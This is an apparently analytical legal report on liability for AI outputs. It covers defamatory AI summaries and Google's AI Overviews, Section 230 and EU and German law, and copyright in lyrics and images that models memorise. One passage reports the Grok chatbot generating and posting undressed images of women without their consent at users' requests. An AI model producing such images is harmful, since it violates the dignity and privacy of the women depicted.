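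The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes two allegations that make Wolf River's case against Google stronger than the earlier cases. Wolf River alleges specific losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer ended on 5 March 2025 despite the chief executive's assurance that the claims were false. Wolf River also appears to be a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence.

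The company also alleges that Google cited numerous sources for the accusation and that none of them contained it. If so, the links gave readers a reason to believe a claim that the linked pages didn't support. This could also matter to negligence. White's evidence in the Walters case was that a provider can't check every answer against the facts, but comparing a sentence with the pages linked beneath it is a much smaller task. Wolf River would still need an expert to explain what a careful search company would have done, evidence that Walters lacked.

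No court had reached those questions by January 2026. Google had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled on 9 January that Google had missed the 30-day deadline for doing so and returned the case to the Minnesota state court. The 30 days began when Wolf River sent a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses for 2024. Wolf River later estimated its damages at about $110 million to $210 million.

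The director, like Wolf River, should collect evidence from whoever cancelled the contract, showing that the person read the summary, when they read it, and whether they had seen the accusation anywhere else. The director should also write promptly to the provider and the deployer, quoting the false sentence exactly and asking for a correction, which Walters failed to do. The letters would establish when each company was told about the false statement.

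### When the user already had the accusation

If the summary faithfully repeats the report's accusation and the consultant shows the summary to nobody, the provider has still arguably published the statement, because the consultant is someone other than the director. In Delaware, the director would have to prove only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the consultant believed it. In Georgia, by contrast, Riehl's disbelief helped to defeat the claim.

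The director would have more trouble proving harm. If the consultant had already read the accusation in the report, any damage to their opinion of the director came from the report, not the summary. The provider would also have a good argument that it was not at fault, since it did what the user asked with a document it had no particular reason to doubt. The director has a stronger case against the report's author.

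The director's claim is stronger if the consultant had never read that page, because the summary then brought the accusation to their attention. It is stronger still if the report mentioned only a dropped investigation and the model turned it into a conviction. The provider can't then argue that the consultant already had the accusation, even though the report prompted it. A lawyer can tell which of these cases applies by comparing the summary with the report.

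If the director uploaded the report and nobody else saw the answer, there was no publication and the claim fails at once.

### When the user passes it on

Riehl never published the accusation against Walters. If Riehl had printed it in an article, readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warnings or known that it couldn't open the link. The warnings would have been evidence against Riehl, because users were supposed to evaluate the accuracy of the output under OpenAI's terms. Riehl's admitted knowledge that the accusation was false would also have been strong evidence of actual malice, which a public figure like Walters must prove.

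The consultant runs a similar risk by sending the summary to a client. The director would usually need to show only that the consultant was careless. If the accusation isn't in the report, the consultant could have found that out by opening it. If it is, the consultant can at least say they relied on a written source, and the dispute is then about whether that source deserved trust. Many US states also protect good-faith communications between people with a shared business interest, such as a consultant and a client, but a speaker who acts recklessly can lose that protection.

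The provider may still be liable after a user repeats the claim. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, the original publisher can also be liable for harm from a repetition that it had reason to expect. A company that sells a tool for vetting suppliers can expect its customers to forward the results. It would argue that it told them to check the results first. That argument seems fair if the user can check the claim against a report they already have, but weaker if the claim came from the model's weights and the user has no document to check.

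### English law

In England the director would have more to prove at the start and less afterwards. The Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that this depends on the statement's actual effect as well as the meaning of its words. Walters would probably have failed this test, because the one person who read the accusation against him didn't believe it. A claimant who lost a contract because a client believed the accusation would have a much better chance.

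In England, the defendant then has to prove that the accusation is substantially true, whereas in the US the plaintiff usually has to prove that it is false. A provider can't prove the truth of a conviction its model invented. An English claimant also doesn't generally have to prove that the publisher was negligent or acted with actual malice. If an English court treated the provider as the publisher, expert evidence of the kind that helped OpenAI in Georgia would carry much less weight, because taking care is not in itself a general defence. A Munich court took a similar view of Google's role in a preliminary ruling that holds the company directly responsible for false claims in its AI summaries (UTS, 2026).

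## Legal protection for passing on other people's content

A provider sued over a false accusation may avoid liability, regardless of fault or harm, if somebody else supplied the content. In the United States, this defence comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The European Union has a narrower version, which a service can lose once it learns about the illegal content.

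### Section 230

Congress wrote Section 230 for websites that carry other people's posts. Its main clause, quoted in Reason, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about the director on Facebook, the director can sue that person but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

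Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists three things a defendant must show to use the Section 230 defence: it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker, and the information comes from another information content provider. An online AI assistant probably meets the first condition, and a defamation claim clearly meets the second, so the argument is about the third. Because the defendant has to prove that condition, a provider that can't show where an accusation came from may lose the defence.

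The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a ruling that applied this definition to LiveRamp, a data company whose marketplace offered dossiers on people. The court denied LiveRamp protection because it was partly responsible for creating the dossiers.

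Courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If "in part" covered every contribution, a website would lose protection by correcting a user's spelling. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The site, which matched people looking for shared housing, required them to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but it protected the site for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

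The judges also gave an example that fits AI summaries well. An editor who trims a user's message for length keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying somebody "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion creates the libel.

Where Section 230 applies, complaints don't remove a provider's immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained repeatedly, but an appeals court held that America Online was immune even after it knew about the posts. The letters that may help Starbuck against Google would make no difference if Section 230 covered the outputs. Section 230 doesn't limit federal intellectual property law, so it is no defence to a copyright claim.

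### Four outputs from one letter

Suppose the consultant receives a letter from a former employee of the supplier and pastes it into an AI assistant. The letter falsely accuses the director of approving invoices for work that nobody did. It also mentions, correctly, that the police looked into the matter and dropped it, and that a cousin with the same surname went to prison for tax fraud. The assistant's answer might contain any of these sentences:

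| Output | Sentence in the answer | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The writer states: "The director approved invoices for work nobody did." | Likely |
| Faithful summary | A former employee accuses the director of approving false invoices. | Disputed |
| Summary that adds a crime | The director has a conviction for invoice fraud. | Unlikely |
| Summary that merges two people | The director went to prison for tax fraud. | Unlikely, despite one helpful precedent |

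The former employee wrote every harmful word of the quotation. The model selected the sentence, but courts have long protected websites that select and arrange other people's material. The director's lawyer could object that the employee wrote a private letter. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit limited protection to material that a reasonable person would think the author had provided for publication online. The provider would reply that the consultant deliberately supplied the letter to an online service.

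The faithful summary rewords an accusation that was already in the letter. Since that accusation is what makes the summary defamatory, the provider has a good argument for protection under the Roommates.com test. A 2026 ruling against Meta, discussed below, supports the opposite view.

The letter supplied the subject, but the model added the conviction. This closely resembles the judges' example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message. The provider might object that the editor changed the message on purpose, whereas the model made a mistake. But the test in the statute is who was responsible for creating the information, and no one else could have been responsible for the claim about a conviction.

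The merged sentence is a harder case because every fact in it came from the letter. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley found a Google search result in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before his name. Google had taken the text from a digest of Texas court rulings that listed an unrelated child-abuse case just before O'Kroley's. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated edits hadn't materially contributed to the alleged defamation.

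A provider would certainly cite that case. But Google's result was an extract with an ellipsis between the two cases, so a careful reader could see that something was missing. The assistant wrote a complete, grammatical sentence claiming a connection that the letter rules out.

The same test applies to content that doesn't come from a user's document. An assistant that quotes a retrieved page is in much the same position as one that quotes the letter. If a model reproduces a memorised newspaper article word for word, the newspaper is arguably the other information content provider, although the AI company would have to prove that the passage came from there. If the model invents an accusation, there is no other provider.

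### The dispute over generated text

Supporters of protection can point out that the statute's definitions cover providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and that summarising a letter is a way of digesting it. They can also reuse OpenAI's argument from the Walters case that a provider can't check every answer, and add that a website can't read every post either.

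The law firm Crowell & Moring also argues for protecting AI platforms, relying partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for an algorithm that recommended terrorist content. The firm compares such an algorithm to a pipe that carries what users have made. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because the Court decided the case under a law on aiding terrorism, not under Section 230, and because a recommendation algorithm, unlike an AI model, doesn't rewrite the content it passes on.

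According to Reason, opponents argue that the chatbot is itself the speaker. Baughman (2026) also argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 doesn't protect the technology. At the hearing in a companion case to Taamneh, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. His remark was not a ruling, and it fits an accusation the AI invented better than a faithful summary. Section 230's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

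AI companies have been slow to test the defence. Fortune (2025) quotes an observer who said the chatbot company Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit against it, and took this as partial recognition that the defence was probably invalid. Google also left the defence out of its motion against Starbuck. But a company might prefer to win on other grounds rather than risk a precedent that would bind it in every later case.

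The closest ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors alleged that scammers had used Facebook ads to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that an advertiser could ask Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an ad promising enormous weekly returns, and the tool would allegedly generate several versions with additional text and images.

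In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a related case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Section 230 protected Meta's distribution of the ads because the scammers alone had created the unlawful content.

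Goldman suggests that the Bouck ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model that repeats a user's text word for word, but not one that writes something new. On that reading, the quotation from the letter would keep its protection and the faithful summary would lose it. The ruling can also be read more narrowly, because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements that deceived them, whereas a faithful summary adds no falsehood to the letter.

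Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in June, less than three months after their initial success. He agreed with Meta that if the company had helped write the ads, the lawsuit was about false statements that had led people to buy shares, and a 1998 federal law bars most such claims under state law. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. By then, no appeals court had reviewed Seeborg's view of Section 230, and he had assumed that the investors' allegations were true.

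Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 at this early stage. Congress could settle the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to remove generative AI from the statute's protection, but it expired without becoming law.

The consultant may have a defence of their own, because Section 230 protects users as well as services. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had reposted somebody else's article in online discussion groups. A consultant who emails the assistant's summary to a client unchanged could use the same reasoning that exposes the AI company to liability, and argue that the summary came from another information content provider, the company. A court might answer that the consultant was partly responsible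 for creating the summary by asking for it. The argument also wouldn't help if the consultant rewrote the accusation or handed over a printed copy.

### The European hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. For damages claims, the company can also lose this protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. According to the law's explanatory recitals, the exemption doesn't cover information that comes from the service itself.

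The exemption would therefore cover the stored copy of the former employee's letter. It seems unlikely to cover a conviction that the model added, since the consultant never supplied one. Article 6 also leaves national courts free to order a service to stop an infringement, so a provider with a good defence to damages may still face an injunction under national law.

In Germany, a person can demand that a *Störer*, or "interferer", stop violating their rights, even if the interferer was not at fault. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts distinguish direct from indirect interferers. Someone who makes a defamatory statement is a direct interferer and must answer for it immediately. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and has to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash*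 (2026) calls this system "notice and take-down".

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied the lenient rule to search engines in 2018. It reasoned that people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that nobody could reasonably expect an operator to check every page before listing it. In 2013 the court had treated Google's autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content, but Google still had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. Google relied on both decisions when two publishers sued it over an AI Overview.

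### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, a search for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overview said the shop was known for dubious business practices and linked it to unrelated companies. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

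The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

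The judges treated Google as a direct interferer, partly because the overview presented the search results in its own words and structure. It answered the user's question with a "yes", and none of the linked pages arranged the material this way. The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

They gave more weight to claims that didn't appear in any cited source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or contained the accusation that they frequently changed their name. This also undermined Google's argument that it couldn't investigate other people's websites, because Google could have found these errors just by comparing the overview with the pages it cited.

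The third reason was that the publishers could not ask an author to remove the accusation, as victims of a defamatory web page normally can, because the authors of the linked pages had never made it. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, people would have no adequate remedy against a false AI statement that took careful checking to disprove.

The judges also rejected Google's argument that readers could check the answer by following the links. Under German press law, a newspaper can't excuse a false headline by printing the correct story inside, because some people read only the front page. The overview was a complete answer and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

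Under the judgment, Google can be liable even for claims that have a source. Google submitted as evidence customer reviews that complained about unwanted payment demands and poor service. The judges held it responsible for the claims based on these reviews because it had used them to formulate statements that didn't appear in them word for word. Google also had to show that these damaging claims were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough. A provider that paraphrases an unreliable source may therefore face nearly as much legal risk in Munich as one whose model invents the accusation.

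The publishers lost on two points. They hadn't disproved a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and the judges didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. Another statement the publishers wanted to prohibit wasn't in either of the overviews before the court.

Google had since changed the overview to warn readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges granted the injunction anyway because the system might generate the old claims again.

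The judges didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. They thought it might be reasonable to require a check only after a complaint. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this could matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is. The case concerned only an injunction, so it didn't settle whether Google would owe damages, for which German law generally requires fault.

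The reasoning applies less clearly to the former employee's letter. Any summary has its own words and structure, but the consultant chose the source and knows that the assistant is summarising it. The director can also sue the former employee over the invoices. Only the provider can answer for a conviction that the model added, so the second and third reasons apply fully to that sentence.

### Berlin, Frankfurt and the appeals

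Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court took a very different view of the same Google feature. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode recommended cheap imitations of its branded scents. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) rejected the company's trademark claim. The judges held that an ordinary user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results, even without an explicit reference to the source. They also found that Google doesn't control what the summary contains, because that depends on what other people have published.

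SKW Schwarz regards the two decisions as compatible. The Berlin summaries largely followed the linked pages, while the Munich overview added accusations, and the question in trademark law is whether a company uses a brand to promote its own business. These differences can explain the results, but the courts still disagree about how people read AI summaries and how much control Google has over them. A provider defending a faithful summary would have a much better chance under the Berlin reasoning.

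Grünecker prefers Berlin's approach, arguing that holding a search company liable for every generated response could encourage it to block too much. Google went further in Munich, claiming that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence.

The Frankfurt Regional Court had considered AI Overviews earlier, on 10 September 2025. A group of doctors objected to an overview of penis enlargement surgery. Surgeons cut the ligaments that hold the hidden part of the penis inside the body, but the overview stated that they sever that part itself and move it outwards. The doctors argued that Google was abusing its market power by obstructing their business with false information. The court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful on that basis. It rejected the doctors' application because, as PPC Land explains, the overview went on to describe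 the ligaments correctly and the judges considered the text as a whole.

Accounts of the Frankfurt ruling differ on whether the court decided whose statement the overview was. PPC Land reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that the overview was merely third-party information and doubted that Google had no influence over the output. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, they left the question open. The ruling therefore supports the Munich judgment only weakly, although Vetrugno lists both in a converging line of German cases.

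Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). That appeal can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, because German procedure doesn't allow preliminary injunctions to be appealed to that court. The highest court may still rule on the issue in a different case. Vetrugno notes that the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

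### Photographs that users supply

The document a user gives a model can also be a photograph. Around the start of 2026, people on X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures in its replies. In January 2026, a class action in federal court in California accused xAI, the company that makes Grok, of producing such images without the women's consent.

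The user supplies the photograph and the request, and the model generates the nudity. If the original picture was harmless, it makes little sense to protect xAI as a company that merely passed on someone else's content. As with the summary that adds a crime, the model added the harmful part, but here the user asked for it.

That request gives xAI its best argument. The company can argue that Grok is a general tool and that the user alone chose to misuse it, much as someone might misuse photo-editing software. In Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit protected neutral tools that people use for unlawful purposes. The women's lawyers can answer with the Bouck ruling, in which the scammers also asked for what they got and the judge still attributed the generated material to Meta. The phrase "in whole or in part" allows a court to hold both the user and the company responsible. But Bouck is one trial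 judge's preliminary ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Seeborg's distinction between creating and distributing content would also matter here. If a user downloads an altered picture and posts it on another website, Section 230 would probably protect that website against most civil claims. xAI has a weaker claim to that protection when Grok itself generates and posts the picture.

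A woman might also sue under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their likeness. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers rights under state law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held in 2021 that it does. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court, limits the exception to federal law.

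In the EU, the hosting exemption could cover the photograph the user uploaded, but the altered picture contains information the user never provided. The origin of that information is also easier to prove than it is for most text. If the original photograph survives, anyone can compare it with the altered picture to see what Grok added.

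## Copyright in text a model reproduces from its training

Suppose the consultant's summary also contains three paragraphs from a trade magazine article that was in neither the report nor any retrieved page. The magazine's publisher can sue for copyright infringement even if every word is true. It has to show that the words were copied from its article, because someone who independently writes the same words doesn't infringe its copyright.

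The provider may have copied the article three times. It first copied the text when it downloaded the article and prepared it for training. If the model memorised the article, the weights may count as a second copy. The text on the consultant's screen is the third. These acts can happen in different countries and require different remedies. A filter that keeps the paragraphs out of future answers stops the third kind of copying but does not change the weights.

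### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs by nine writers. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and several children's songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich court that later ruled against Google's AI Overview decided the case largely in GEMA's favour (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, case 42 O 14139/24).

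GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions about named songs, such as what the lyrics were, who wrote them, how the chorus went, and what the first and second verses were. The judgment states as fact, not merely as GEMA's allegation, that ChatGPT ran no online search, so the lyrics didn't come from a web page. For the tests with GPT-4o, the lawyers set up custom assistants and switched off their search function.

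They had also told those assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. OpenAI argued that this instruction, together with repeated attempts, had provoked the outputs. The judges relied on the short questions and didn't separately discuss the instruction, an omission OpenAI may be able to use on appeal. But the instruction contained no lyrics, so the lyrics in the outputs must have come from somewhere else.

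The judges inferred memorisation, although nobody had found the lyrics by inspecting the model's weights. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data, and the model produced recognisable lyrics in response to questions that supplied little more than a title. The judges considered the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

OpenAI tried to show that a user can steer a model into producing almost anything. It gave the model a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. One asked for another word for "without breath", and another for six times six. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", another of the nine songs. The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case because it took far more steering than GEMA's lawyers had used.

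Many of the outputs were partly wrong. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus word for word and then made up a first verse. OpenAI argued that such answers were hallucinations, not reproductions. The judges held that the invented lines didn't make the genuine ones unrecognisable, and that 15 genuine words from "Männer" were enough to infringe. An answer can therefore infringe copyright even if most of it is made up.

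### The weights as a copy

OpenAI's main defence was that a model doesn't store texts. The company argued that a model's weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data, that no identifiable part of them corresponds to a particular song, and that a particular sequence of words only has a probability once somebody enters a prompt.

The judges didn't think they had to settle how memorisation works. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, with a device if necessary. An MP3 file discards part of the original sound, and some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file, yet both can be copies. The judges considered it enough that simple questions could make the model reproduce the lyrics.

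German scholars disagree about this finding. Förster (2026) notes that some have endorsed it, while the judgment cites a leading commentary that takes a narrower view of when a model contains a copy.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns and trends. Companies may copy works for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. The judges accepted that the exception can apply to AI training and that it covers the copies a company makes while preparing its training data. GEMA hadn't challenged those copies. The judges held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the weights, because those copies serve no further analysis.

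OpenAI had described the reproduction of training text as a rare bug that it was working to fix. This weakened its case, because an accidental copy is hard to present as one made for analysis. OpenAI replied that legislators knew about AI training when they wrote the exception, so it must also cover any copies that training leaves behind. The judges answered that authors aren't paid under the exception because analysis alone doesn't compete with their work, whereas a model that can reproduce a song does.

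The judges went further and wrote that if providers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Read literally, that would threaten any provider that trains on protected texts without a licence, even if its model never reproduces them for a user.

The EU's highest court may not resolve the issue soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a pending case about the Gemini chatbot's use of news articles, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training are hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the disputed articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discussed the questions anyway and concluded that training involves copying. The court doesn't have to follow his advice, and if it agrees that the questions are hypothetical, it can leave them unanswered.

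### Why OpenAI was responsible for the outputs

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, because the model produces output only after the user enters a prompt. The judges held OpenAI responsible because it controlled the content of the output. It had selected the training data, designed and trained the models, and operated them, and none of the wording came from the users' questions. The judges distinguished ChatGPT from an online radio recording service, whose customers choose what to record and therefore make the copies themselves. They left open the possibility that a user who provokes an output could become responsible for it instead.

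They also found OpenAI at least negligent. In 2021 researchers had published a study of text memorised by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, and the company had helped them confirm that more than 600 passages came from the training data.

OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics, both in the weights and in its answers, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also disclose its related revenue and pay damages, which have yet to be set. OpenAI had told the court that current methods can't make a model unlearn a particular text, and it asked for at least six months to comply. The judges refused because training a new model takes six months by OpenAI's own estimate, and GEMA had sent its warning letter a year earlier. They added that OpenAI could also buy a licence.

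OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA's second case concerned Suno, an American service that generates songs. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the court postponed its judgment from 12 June to 31 July 2026 and again ruled largely for GEMA.

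The test differed from the one in the OpenAI case. According to the judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics of six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", with the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", then selected the outputs that showed the copying most clearly.

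Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts, as CMS explains. That argument was stronger than OpenAI's, because GEMA had supplied half of each song. But GEMA hadn't supplied the tunes, and Suno didn't dispute that it had trained its model on all six songs. The court held Suno, not the user, responsible for the outputs. It also treated the memorised songs in the model's weights as copies, and again refused to apply the text and data mining exception.

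Unlike the OpenAI judgment, this one also prohibits copying for training, even though Suno trained its model in the United States. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloads. SKW Schwarz reports that the Munich judges applied US law to this copying and rejected fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the judgment the first in Europe to find that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. The order for damages covers the weights and the outputs in Germany, but not the training.

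Suno's model runs on servers close to its users, including servers in Germany, so the court could prohibit the copy in the weights under German law. The judgment isn't final, and Suno has said it disagrees and is considering an appeal.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued the developer, Stability AI, for training the model on its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

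That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that somebody else made. Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because Stability would have infringed its copyright by making them in the UK (Adde (2026), *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the law can apply to something intangible, such as weights. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

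In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, noting that the point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software generally. The appeal was still pending in May 2026.

Getty won a small part of the case under trade mark law. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with distorted but recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks, and Stability blamed the users who wrote the prompts. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that Smith held Stability responsible because it controlled the training data. She refused Stability permission to appeal on that point. The finding covers only a few isolated examples from older versions.

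### Why Munich and London disagree

| Act of copying | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno | Getty v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Not in dispute | Infringement, under US law | Claim withdrawn |
| Weights | Infringing copy | Infringing copy | Not an infringing copy |
| Output | OpenAI responsible | Suno responsible | Copyright claim dropped, but Stability responsible for some watermarks |

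Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence. GEMA showed the judges lyrics the model had produced. Getty's argument didn't depend on any photograph being in the weights, and Getty still argues on appeal that an infringing copy needn't contain a copy of the work. If Getty had used a simple prompt to produce one of its photographs almost unchanged, Smith could hardly have written that the model stored and reproduced nothing.

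The laws also differ. The Munich judges applied an EU directive that covers copying "in any form", and they read it broadly. Smith had to decide, under a statute written with physical goods in mind, whether the weights were an article that somebody could unlawfully import. A British court might therefore disagree with the Munich court even if it had GEMA's evidence, though Smith's reasoning suggests that proof that the model had memorised a work would have mattered to her.

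The type of model is only a limited explanation for the different rulings. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, while ChatGPT predicts tokens. But Suno's system combines both techniques, and the Munich court still found copies in it.

The number of times a work appears in the training data probably matters more. The Munich judges noted that researchers suspect repetition is a main cause of memorisation. The lyrics of a hit song are on many websites, and Getty's watermark is on millions of pictures, whereas a single stock photograph may appear only a few times. That would explain why Stable Diffusion reproduced the watermark more readily than the photographs beneath it. The trade magazine article in the consultant's summary is more like the stock photograph, so its publisher would need good evidence that the model had memorised it.

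### Rulings in the United States

The leading American decisions of 2025 dealt mostly with training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June that training Claude on books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He assumed for the sake of argument that the model had memorised the authors' books. But the authors didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic had filters to block such text. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if infringing outputs had reached users.

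Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. The experts couldn't get Meta's model to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text.

In the closest American equivalent of GEMA's case, music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in Claude's answers. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its filters in place while the case continued, so the judge didn't have to decide then whether the earlier answers infringed copyright. In October Judge Stein, who is also hearing the New York Times case, allowed a group of authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's outputs. He held that a jury could find a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* too similar to the novel, but he didn't decide whether fair use applied. In the New York Times case, which directly concerns articles that ChatGPT reproduced,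 the parties were still disputing evidence in July 2026.

These American rulings give a provider more freedom to train than the Munich ruling does, and they depend less on whether the weights are a copy. An output that reproduces a long passage therefore matters more in the United States, because it is harder to defend as fair use than the training itself.

### When an unusual prompt makes the user the copier

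OpenAI has accused both GEMA and the New York Times of manipulating its model into copying. How much of the protected work the prompt contained matters more than how odd the prompt was, though an odd prompt makes the argument sound stronger. A fair test is to remove everything the user supplied from the output and see what protected text is left.

Removing what the user supplied leaves very little of the answer to OpenAI's riddle, because the clues specified it word by word. A model that had never encountered either song could have solved them. Removing the title from ChatGPT's answers to GEMA's questions leaves almost the entire lyric. The Suno prompts fall in between, because the user supplied the words but not the melody. If someone pastes in 100 words of the magazine article and the model continues with the next 300, the source of those 300 words still needs to be explained.

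Repeating a prompt doesn't change the result of this test, because the 176th identical prompt contains no more of the melody than the first. But a court assessing the harm should know how many attempts it took, because if a song comes out once in 176 attempts, few ordinary users will ever receive it.

A successful argument about prompts protects a provider only against the claim over the output. If a model reproduces an article in response to a bizarre prompt that contains none of its text, that is good evidence that the weights contain the article. LG München I treated simple prompts as a way to prove memorisation but did not require them, and held that a copy can exist even if only someone with special knowledge can retrieve it.

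The consultant didn't ask for the magazine article, so the provider would struggle to blame them for its appearance in the summary. But the consultant could be responsible for publishing the summary, because they would be making and distributing new copies. In the United States, not knowing that a text is copied is no defence to infringement, though it can reduce the damages. The consultant might have found the article in time by searching the web for a distinctive sentence from those three paragraphs.

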